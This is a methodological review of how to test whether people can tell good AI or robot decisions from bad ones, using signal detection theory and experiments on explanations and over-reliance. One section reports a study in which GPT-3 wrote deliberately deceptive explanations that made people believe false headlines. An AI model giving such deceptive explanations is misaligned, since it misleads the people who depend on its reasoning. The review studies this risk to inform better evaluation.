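Even a fair comparison would not have shown whether people could judge a system's decision. The planner had no information about how many points each goal was worth and just found a plan that included the goals a participant had selected. Participants were therefore looking for a good plan themselves, using the explanations to see what was possible.

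A later study from the same line of work shows why an experiment needs its own comparison group without explanations. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 66 people planned a parent's afternoon and could discuss their plans with a language model, while 65 others did the same task but chose from a fixed set of questions and read template-based answers. The two groups' best plans averaged 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27, which is not a significant difference, although people rated the conversations as more helpful. The researchers left out a group without explanations because an earlier study had found that such explanations worked better than none. But the later study used a completely redesigned interface, so the earlier result may not carry over. The similar scores could mean that both kinds of explanation helped, or that neither did.

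## Scoring the answers

The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor score, because if 90% of the decisions are good, someone who calls every decision good is right 90% of the time. Counting only the bad decisions that people catch is no better, because someone who rejects everything gets full marks. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point about tests in which job candidates check an AI assistant's work. They suggest putting true but surprising statements next to the errors, and also scoring candidates on whether they leave correct content alone.

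A tester needs to know how often people accept good decisions and how often they catch bad ones. But a change in both rates can be hard to interpret. If people who read explanations accept more good decisions but catch fewer bad ones, they may have become worse judges, or they may only have become more willing to approve any decision.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people tell two kinds of event apart when the evidence is unclear, separates these two possibilities. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) follows the custom of using "signal" for the rare event that somebody has to detect. In a test of decision quality, the signal is a bad decision. Calling a bad decision bad is a hit, and calling a good decision bad is a false alarm.

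The model assumes that every decision looks bad to some degree. Bad decisions look worse on average, but some good ones look worse than some bad ones, so a graph of how bad they look would show two overlapping bell curves, which the basic model takes to be equally wide. The person picks a cutoff and calls everything beyond it bad. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cutoff. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

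d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A person who catches seven of ten bad decisions and accepts eight of ten good ones has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to calculate d′ and c for several kinds of task.

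When a bad decision is the signal, a positive c means a tendency to call decisions good. Researchers who define the signal differently get the opposite sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a negative c means a tendency to accept advice. A tester should state which sign convention they used next to the results.

The formulas break down for someone who approves all twenty decisions, because both rates are 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, is the log-linear correction:

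H = (hits + 0.5) / (bad decisions + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (good decisions + 1)

The person who approves everything then has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.045, which give a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.69. These scores fit her answers, which don't distinguish good decisions from bad ones and strongly favor approval. The tester should correct everyone's rates, not only the extreme ones, so that the scores stay comparable. The correction makes d′ slightly too low on average. For the person with seven hits and two false alarms, it reduces d′ from 1.37 to 1.22.

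The correction can mislead when a test contains few bad decisions. If only two of the twenty are bad, the person who approves everything gets a corrected hit rate of 0.17 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. Her d′ is 0.97, although she never distinguished one decision from another. This is another reason to show equal numbers of good and bad decisions.

A leaning is not necessarily a mistake. How readily someone should call a decision bad depends on how common bad decisions are and what each kind of error costs. Peh and colleagues and Douer and Meyer give equivalent formulas for the best cutoff. If the cost of an error means the loss compared with the right answer, they reduce to

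β* = (share of good decisions ÷ share of bad decisions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A person should call a decision bad when a bad decision would be at least β* times as likely as a good one to give them the impression they have. The best value of c is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. When half the decisions are bad and both errors are equally serious, the best c is zero. When one decision in ten is bad, someone with a d′ of 1.9 is right most often with a c of about 1.2, but then catches only about 42% of the bad decisions. If missing a bad decision is nine times as serious as a false alarm, the best c is zero again. *Beyond AI advice* similarly argues that accepting more AI advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

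### The delivery-robot results in these terms

One can calculate d′ and c for a typical person and item from the regression that Sukkerd and colleagues fitted to their delivery-robot data. The log-odds of a correct answer about a good plan without an explanation are 0.75. An explanation adds 1.34, and a bad plan subtracts 1.01. For a bad plan with an explanation, the log-odds are therefore 1.08, which corresponds to 75% correct answers.

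| | Right on good plans | Right on bad plans | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% | 1.89 | 0.28 |

People could barely tell good plans from bad ones without explanations (d′ = 0.3), but did much better with them (d′ = 1.9). In an evenly split test, someone with no bias would be right 56% of the time at a d′ of 0.3 and 83% of the time at 1.9. Both groups leaned slightly towards saying that the plan was the best available. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, but made people only 1.3 times as likely to be right about good plans and 1.7 times as likely to be right about bad ones.

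The large rise in d′ is a real result, but the steady c is mostly a product of the model. The regression adds the same 1.34 to the log-odds of being right on good and bad plans. This raises the log-odds of answering "good" on good plans and "bad" on bad plans by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out in c. Measured in log-odds instead of z, the model makes the bias the same in both groups, 0.505, whatever the participants did. The bias moves from 0.31 to 0.28 in the table only because the two scales have slightly different shapes.

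In a regression that predicts correct answers, the interaction term tests for a shift in bias by letting explanations help more with one kind of plan than with the other. Sukkerd and colleagues left this term out of their final model and did not report its size.

The study had only about 75 answers about bad plans in each group. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift in c of about half a unit. A shift of that size towards approval would mean people with explanations accepted 43% of the bad plans instead of 25%. The study would often have missed smaller shifts, so although it gives good evidence that explanations improved discrimination, it gives little evidence about bias.

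### What accuracy can hide

People's accuracy can rise even when they become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation of each.

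| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

If wrong advice is the signal, these rates give a d′ of 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. The second group differed mainly in following the AI more often, which raised its accuracy because most of the advice was right. If half the advice had been wrong, the same rates would have given the two groups nearly the same accuracy, 55.8% and 56.4%.

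Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by the share of correct decisions. On that measure, their data supported the hypothesis that explanations help (one-sided p = 0.025). But they also tested whether explanations made people follow correct advice more often without making them follow wrong advice more often, and found no significant difference. They warn against taking the higher accuracy as evidence that explanations help people recognise bad advice.

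Accuracy can also stay the same while people's errors change. Suppose two groups each have a d′ of 1.9 and half the decisions are bad. The first group has a c of 0.3, so it misses 26% of the bad decisions and wrongly rejects 11% of the good ones. The second has a c of −0.3, so it misses 11% and wrongly rejects 26%. Both groups are right about 82% of the time, but an operator whose job is to stop bad routes would much prefer the second group's results.

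In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found such a shift in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. One group worked alone. Three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The first of these saw only the recommendation, the second also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third could also explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

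Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but c did. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation, and 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in c from those working alone. A tester who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the design of the AI tool made no difference.

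The signal in this experiment was the presence of a theme, not a bad recommendation, so the lower c means that people needed less evidence to say they had found a theme. It does not show that they accepted more of the AI's mistakes, since the AI could also be wrong by missing a theme. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. To support that conclusion, they would need to test whether the recommendations shifted c less for people who knew more.

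### Scoring confidence

Sukkerd and colleagues combine correctness and confidence into one score by making the confidence rating negative when an answer is wrong. This sensibly penalises confident mistakes, but it also rewards exaggerated confidence. Someone who has probability p of being right and reports confidence k has an expected score of k(2p − 1), so a person who thinks she is 55% likely to be right does best by claiming to be completely confident. For the same reason, a group that is right more than half the time can raise its average score by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

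The separate results for confidence and accuracy are more informative. Without explanations, people's average confidence about bad plans was about 2.8 out of 4, although a typical answer had a 44% chance of being right. With explanations, confidence rose to 3.2 and the chance of being right rose to 75%. We cannot say whether 3.2 was too confident, because nobody defined what probability each rating meant.

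A tester can avoid this problem by asking participants for a probability, such as how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100%, that the decision was bad. The tester then groups the decisions rated around 10%, around 20%, and so on, and plots the share in each group that were bad, which gives a calibration curve. If only 60% of the decisions rated at 90% were bad, participants were overconfident at that level. Each group needs many answers, so the curve describes a set of participants better than it describes one person.

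People can be well calibrated without being able to judge decisions. If half the decisions in a test are bad, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A proper scoring rule also rewards telling them apart. It is "proper" because people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability that a decision is bad and the truth (1 if it is bad, 0 if it is good), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes a decision is 70% likely to be bad expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%.

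The Brier score, like the percentage of correct answers, depends on the base rate. If one decision in ten is bad, a person who always gives a 10% chance that the decision is bad gets an average score of 0.09, which looks excellent. Testers should therefore report the score separately for good and bad decisions, or compare it with the score from this uninformed strategy.

### Weighting errors by their cost

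Hit rates treat all bad decisions alike. Suppose the cautious recipient judges Route B in three versions, with regrets of $1, $3 and $7. One participant accepts only the $1 mistake and another accepts only the $7 mistake. Both have a hit rate of two in three. A tester can instead divide the total regret of the bad decisions a person accepted by the total regret of all the bad decisions. By this measure, the first participant let through 9% of the avoidable cost and the second 64%.

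Wrong rejections also cause losses, and leaving these out of the score would reward people for rejecting everything. The loss depends on what happens next. If the cautious recipient rejects Route A and insists on Route B, she loses $3. If she rejects A but the robot only rechecks its plan and goes ahead, she loses the time the recheck takes. The tester can get the figure for the first case by asking which route she would prefer. The weighted score is best reported next to the ordinary rates, because one item with a large loss can dominate it.

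Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish losses caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from losses caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. Their method applies when people make their own choice, see the AI's, and then decide which to follow. It uses only cases where the two choices differ.

For example, suppose the recipient and the robot choose different routes for ten deliveries. At her prices, the robot's route is $3 cheaper than hers for six deliveries, $1 more expensive for two and $5 more expensive for the other two. She takes the robot's route eight times, for the six deliveries where it is cheaper and the two where it costs $5 more. The table shows what she would save with different strategies, compared with always taking the more expensive route.

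| Strategy | Saving |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the robot, which beats always using her own route ($12) | $18 |
| What she actually did | $20 |
| The best she could do while following the robot eight times | $28 |
| Benchmark: follow whichever route is better each time | $30 |

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is $12, the most that she could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of this gap:

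reliance loss = ($30 − $28) / $12 = 0.17

discrimination loss = ($28 − $20) / $12 = 0.67

She relies on the robot too much, since under the benchmark she would follow it only six times. But this over-reliance accounts for only $2 of the $10 she loses. She loses the other $8 by following the robot in the wrong cases, and a warning to trust it less would not help her identify them.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. The researchers who ran it suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly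 rational person would have gained little by adding human judgement. That experiment could not have shown much benefit from working together, whatever explanations people saw.

This split resembles the one between sensitivity and bias, but it is measured in money and doesn't assume bell curves. The hard part is calculating the benchmark, which is the best result a perfectly rational person could expect from the available information. If every case is unique, the data can't show how predictable each one was. Treating each case as fully predictable makes the benchmark too high, so Guo and colleagues also checked their conclusions after grouping similar cases. The problem is smaller for a simulated robot, because the tester knows the cost of every route and what each participant saw.

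### Measures of reliance

Studies of AI advice often use two other measures, which also require people to answer before and after seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas:

relative AI reliance = cases where a wrong first answer became right after correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = cases where a right first answer stayed right despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

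Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. (Their appendix misprints the formula for relative self-reliance so that it always equals 1.) Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 studies, while 13 measured over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis argue for a standard set of measures because results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own.

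Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who never switches scores the reverse. When relative AI reliance rises and relative self-reliance falls, people may simply have become more willing to follow the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

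Relative reliance shows whether the advice changed the recipient's mind, which a verdict cannot show because a recipient who approves Route A may have wanted it all along. But both relative reliance measures leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, which is a serious gap in a test of decision quality. If the recipient first picks Route C and the robot does too, she may approve a decision that is bad by her own priorities, and neither measure counts it.

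Asking for a first answer also changes the task. A recipient who has worked out her own route has compared the options before she sees the robot's explanation, so she may judge it more carefully than she would in the corridor. Relative AI reliance can also be a coarse measure. A skilled participant may start with a wrong answer only twice in a whole test, and her score can then be only 0%, 50% or 100%. Verdicts are the better main measure of whether people can recognise a bad decision. Reliance measures suit tests in which people choose an action and can change it.

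### Statistical models

Calculating d′ separately for each person works poorly when people judge only a few decisions. A mixed-effects model uses all the answers at once and allows for differences between people and between items. It can estimate d′ and c directly if it predicts the verdict instead of whether the verdict was correct:

z(probability of answering "bad") = β₀ + β₁B + β₂E + β₃BE

B is +½ for a bad decision and −½ for a good one, and E is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for the others. Without explanations, d′ is β₁ and c is −β₀. Explanations change d′ by β₃ and c by −β₂, so the interaction coefficient β₃ tests for better discrimination and β₂ tests for a shift in bias. In the delivery-robot regression, which predicted correctness, the explanation coefficient tested for better discrimination and the interaction tested for a shift in bias. A tester should decide which coefficient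 answers the main question before collecting data.

The meaning of the intercept depends on how B is coded. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of when people expect antibiotics, codes B as 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent. With this coding, the intercept is the distance from the cutoff to the centre of the no-signal curve instead of to the midpoint. This distance grows whenever people get better at recognising good decisions. In the delivery-robot data, it rises from 0.47 to 1.23 with explanations, which would look like a large shift towards approval even though c hardly changes.

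Confidence ratings fit into the same framework. In *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, 200 students used a three-level scale to rate how certain they were that words were spelled correctly. The model estimated one value of d′ and a separate cutoff between each pair of neighbouring levels. A tester could use a scale from "certainly good" to "certainly bad" in the same way, and each answer would give more information than a simple "good" or "bad".

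The model should let both people and items vary. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives each person their own bias and, where the data allow it, their own d′. Items can vary more than people. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the cars differed a great deal in difficulty, but people hardly differed in accuracy once the model accounted for the cars. For a question that 65% of people answer correctly, making the car one standard deviation harder would reduce that to 42%. In Sukkerd and colleagues' data, 75% of answers about bad plans with explanations would be correct for an average item, compared with 63% for an item one standard deviation harder.

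If explanations help with some items more than others, the statistical model should also let their effect vary by item. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a benefit on a few maps for a general one. Recruiting more participants does not solve this, because they would all judge the same maps.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose people accept 25% of bad decisions without explanations, and the tester wants to know whether explanations raise this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 329 independent answers about bad decisions in each group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% requires about 1,251 in each group.

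Answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who accepts one bad decision is more likely to accept another. If each person judges m bad decisions and the correlation between those answers is ρ, the tester has to multiply the number of answers needed under independence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With three bad decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 395 answers, or 132 people. With ten bad decisions each, 63 people are enough, and with twenty, 48. The number of people falls more slowly as m grows because each further answer from the same person adds less new information. Participants may also tire and start answering carelessly.

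These figures cover only the comparison of how often people accept bad decisions. Each person also has to judge good decisions, or the tester cannot separate bias from sensitivity. The calculation also assumes that explanations have the same effect on every item. A more reliable method is to simulate the whole experiment many times, using the variation between people and between items measured in a pilot, and count how often the planned model detects the effect.

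## Finding out whether explanations cause over-trust

To test whether an explanation makes people accept bad decisions, a tester can compare a group that reads it with a group that doesn't, measuring how often each group accepts good decisions and how often it accepts bad ones. Suppose recipients who read no explanation accept 70% of the delivery robot's good routes and 50% of its bad ones.

### Better judgement, persuasion or wariness

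If recipients who read the explanation accept more good routes and fewer bad ones, it has helped them tell the two apart.

| Better judgement | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good routes accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Bad routes accepted | 50% | 30% |

If they accept more of both, the explanation has persuaded them to approve more readily, whatever the robot did.

| Persuasion | Without explanation | With explanation |
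|---|---|---|
| Good routes accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Bad routes accepted | 50% | 70% |

If an explanation leads people to accept fewer good routes as well as fewer bad ones, it has made them wary, and they catch more bad routes only because they reject more routes of every kind.

| Wariness | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good routes accepted | 70% | 50% |
| Bad routes accepted | 50% | 30% |

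Testers need the acceptance rates for both good and bad routes. Acceptance of good routes rises to 85% with either better judgement or persuasion, so that rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, the rate for bad routes alone cannot distinguish better judgement from wariness. In signal-detection terms, better judgement raises d′ from 0.52 to 1.56 and hardly changes c. Persuasion and wariness leave d′ at about 0.5, but persuasion raises c from 0.26 to 0.78 and wariness lowers it to −0.26.

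As in the used-car experiment, measuring only accuracy can make persuasion look like a success. If one route in ten is bad, the persuaded recipients' accuracy rises from 68% to 79.5%, even though they now accept 70% of the bad routes.

Real results are often mixed. If acceptance of good routes rises from 70% to 90% and acceptance of bad ones from 50% to 55%, people have become better at telling them apart (d′ is now 1.16) but also accept slightly more bad routes. Percentages can also mislead near the top of the scale. When people already accept 95% of good routes, an explanation that makes them more willing to accept any route will mostly raise acceptance of bad ones, so a tester should check d′ and c before concluding that the explanation damaged people's judgement.

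An explanation can persuade someone to accept a bad decision without causing over-trust. If it gives a false collision figure that the recipient can't check, she has been misinformed, and approving the route may be reasonable. It is over-trust only if she had the means to find the error and didn't use them. If an explanation that contains no information also makes people accept more bad decisions, they must be responding to something other than content.

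### What experiments have found

In most of the relevant experiments, an AI recommends an answer to a question the participant has to answer, and the participant can follow the advice or override it. Following correct advice corresponds to accepting a good decision, and following wrong advice to accepting a bad one.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues varied the written explanations separately from the verdicts on photographs and technical data, which required four groups of 60 people. Across all four groups, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People followed wrong advice 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% of the time with them.

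With explanations, people accepted both correct and wrong advice more often, as we would expect if explanations persuaded them whether or not the advice was correct. However, the rise for wrong advice could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the data fit anything from a 31% fall to a 20% rise in the odds of overriding wrong advice. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explanations helped people notice errors, but it does not establish that they made people miss more.

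The separate verdicts had a clearer effect. When the verdict from the photographs agreed with the one from the technical data, showing people both raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. This is persuasion, because participants became more inclined to follow the advice (c rose from 0.43 to 0.76) without getting better at telling whether it was right (d′ fell from 0.23 to 0.17). Agreement between the verdicts was no guide to whether the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model. A robot would give a similar impression of independent support if it reported that its route planner and its collision checker both favoured Route A, when both relied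 on the same outdated map.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured persuasion separately from understanding. They define an explanation's persuasive power as its capacity to make people follow advice, correct or not. Healthy volunteers imagined they had type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with help from a simulated system. One group read rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group read about similar past situations, and a third got no explanation.

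In an experiment that tested the understanding of 45 people, explanations that gave rules helped participants identify which factor had determined the advice, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the advice in new situations. A second experiment, also with 45 people, measured how often people followed advice that was right two-thirds of the time. They followed it more often when they had rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001), but the number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19).

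The evidence about rules is fragile because it depends on leaving out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. Groups of about 15 are also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The overall rate at which people follow advice doesn't show whether they were persuaded or used their judgement, because someone who follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice follows 66.7% of it, and so does someone who follows a random two-thirds. Asking participants didn't solve this, since how well they thought they could tell good advice from bad did not correlate significantly with how often they decided correctly (r = 0.15).

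Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that explanations did not significantly change how often people used an AI's verdict (p = 0.16), and this held for right and wrong verdicts alike. The 208 participants judged the AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, and half the verdicts were wrong. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third read an empty explanation that repeated the verdict and the certainty. Participants followed right verdicts much more often than wrong ones, probably because they could open two documents of evidence for each claim. All but three people opened at least one document during the test, and 64% opened both for every claim.

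These results are fairly typical. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiments have generally not confirmed that explanations make people rely on AI more appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) adds that even where explanations raised accuracy, it is unclear whether they improved people's decisions or just convinced them to trust the AI blindly.

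### Whether people read what the system writes

One hope is that explanations will expose discriminatory advice. If an AI predicts that a student will drop out and cites the student's family background, a person can object, but only if they read the explanation carefully. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) started from this hope in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but ended up studying how much attention people give to explanations. Their experiment does not measure whether people notice discrimination.

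One study analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction, in most groups with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the plainly wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

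Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to read on. Other things being equal, participants spent about 46% less time on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice. If this holds generally, people are least likely to examine a discriminatory recommendation when they share the prejudice behind it.

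Careful readers can also miss invented facts. In *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a language model explained the actions of simulated robots on a search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. In 1,106 comparisons, 40 people chose which of two explanations better helped them understand what a robot was doing. About half the explanations from one method contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. Participants' preferences did not differ significantly between these and the same method's sound explanations, even though participants could see what the robot did next.

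Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants either failed to notice the invented statements or noticed them and found the explanations just as helpful. The experiment asked only for preferences, so its results fit both interpretations. A tester could check whether participants notice inventions by asking them to mark any statement they believe is false before they give their verdict. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023 and may invent less, but that would not make the remaining inventions easier to spot.

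### When the explanation is wrong

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues) notes that researchers have studied wrong advice but largely neglected wrong explanations. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception, an experiment in which 136 people identified birds from photographs. Each person named 12 birds, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and three of its explanations in each group were wrong. For some participants the explanation was a description of the bird, and for others it was the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data.

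An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong one. An incorrect description gave the bird a feature that the named species lacks, such as a grey head. An incorrect set of photographs showed mostly other species.

When the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, correct explanations made the participant more likely to switch to the right answer, especially among the 53 non-experts. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, participants were less likely to keep their answer if all the photographs matched the AI's wrong one. Morrison and colleagues describe this effect the other way round in one passage, but their coefficient is negative (−1.40, p < 0.01). A negative effect makes sense because three matching photographs make a mistaken identification look well supported, while photographs of other birds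 suggest it may be wrong. In these cases, neither the correctness of the written descriptions nor whether the AI wrote "definitely" or "might be" had a detectable effect.

A robot test can use the same four combinations of good and bad decisions with right and wrong explanations. The combination that risks over-trust is a bad decision with an explanation that makes it look good, such as one that overstates the collisions on the better route. An error that contradicts the decision, such as a report that Route B was both faster and safer than the chosen route, would be more likely to make the participant suspicious.

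*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made them less accurate during the task and also later, when they worked alone. According to the paper, such experiments measure accuracy, so they cannot establish whether wrong explanations distort people's understanding of the AI or only change how much they rely on it.

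A language model can also produce deliberately false explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 1,192 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). Participants rated how true each statement seemed, read an AI's feedback, and could revise their rating. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

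Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, but explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion. The comparison with unexplained verdicts is more useful to a tester, because the verdict was equally wrong with and without the explanation. The gap between deceptive and honest explanations is harder to interpret, since people who already leaned towards the truth may have had less room to shift their beliefs when the AI agreed with them.

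The researchers selected relevant and coherent explanations, so the experiment tested GPT-3's deceptive explanations at their best. Current models write far better, and their deceptive explanations may well be more convincing. Reference answers can also easily be wrong. One published example treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

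### Why fluent text can persuade without informing

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their aim. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that is neither faithful nor useful. Readers can judge an explanation's coherence from the text alone, but they usually need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

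Even a faithful explanation may not contain what the reader needs to judge a decision. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the AI had reached its advice without giving people new evidence about the car. Suppose a robot truthfully reports that it compared 214 routes using its latest sensor data and chose the best balance of speed and safety. The reader may feel that she understands, like Towers and colleagues' overconfident participants, but she can't tell from the report whether the robot chose well, because it would give the same report after a bad decision.

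A measure that Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use for another purpose makes this precise. The weight of evidence that an observation x gives to a hypothesis h is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If the robot is equally likely to print an explanation after a good decision and a bad one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change anyone's verdict. An explanation such as "Route B would have saved five minutes but added 0.4 expected collisions" can change it, because a recipient who knows how she weighs time against collisions can use the figures to work out whether the robot was right. Before running a test, a designer can compare the explanations of known good and bad decisions. If a reader who knows the priorities and does the arithmetic perfectly could not tell them apart, participants cannot be expected to either, and any change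 in their acceptance rates means the explanations made them more trusting or more wary without helping them judge the decisions.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give the strongest evidence that explanations need not cause over-trust. They argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

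Participants solved mazes with four possible exits, with help from a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. In some groups the AI also highlighted its path, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted path did not detectably reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, where people could find the exit fairly easily on their own. It did reduce over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Accuracy also rose in those mazes, so people had not just become more suspicious of all the AI's answers.

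Further experiments varied how much effort checking took and how much people gained from it. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people relied on wrong answers more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. In an exploratory group of 15 people, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate could still be several per cent.

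For the robot's recipient, the argument comes down to a simple rule. If p is the chance that a decision is bad and L is what she loses by accepting a bad one, checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < p × L

Suppose the cautious recipient loses $3 when the robot wrongly takes Route B, values her time at $1 a minute, and can always catch the mistake and avoid the loss by checking. In a test where half the decisions are bad, checking is worth up to $1.50 to her, or 90 seconds of her time. On an ordinary working day, when one decision in ten is bad, it is worth up to 30 cents, or 18 seconds. An explanation that cuts the time needed to check from ten minutes to one would therefore lead her to check in the test but not at work.

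This account fits many of the results. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations spared people a laborious search of the map, which would explain why they improved judgement so much. Mishra and colleagues' participants still had to work out what the car was worth, even with an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues' volunteers could read the system's rule about temperature but had no way to tell whether it was a good rule. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people could already check the evidence with a click, and the explanations didn't make checking any easier.

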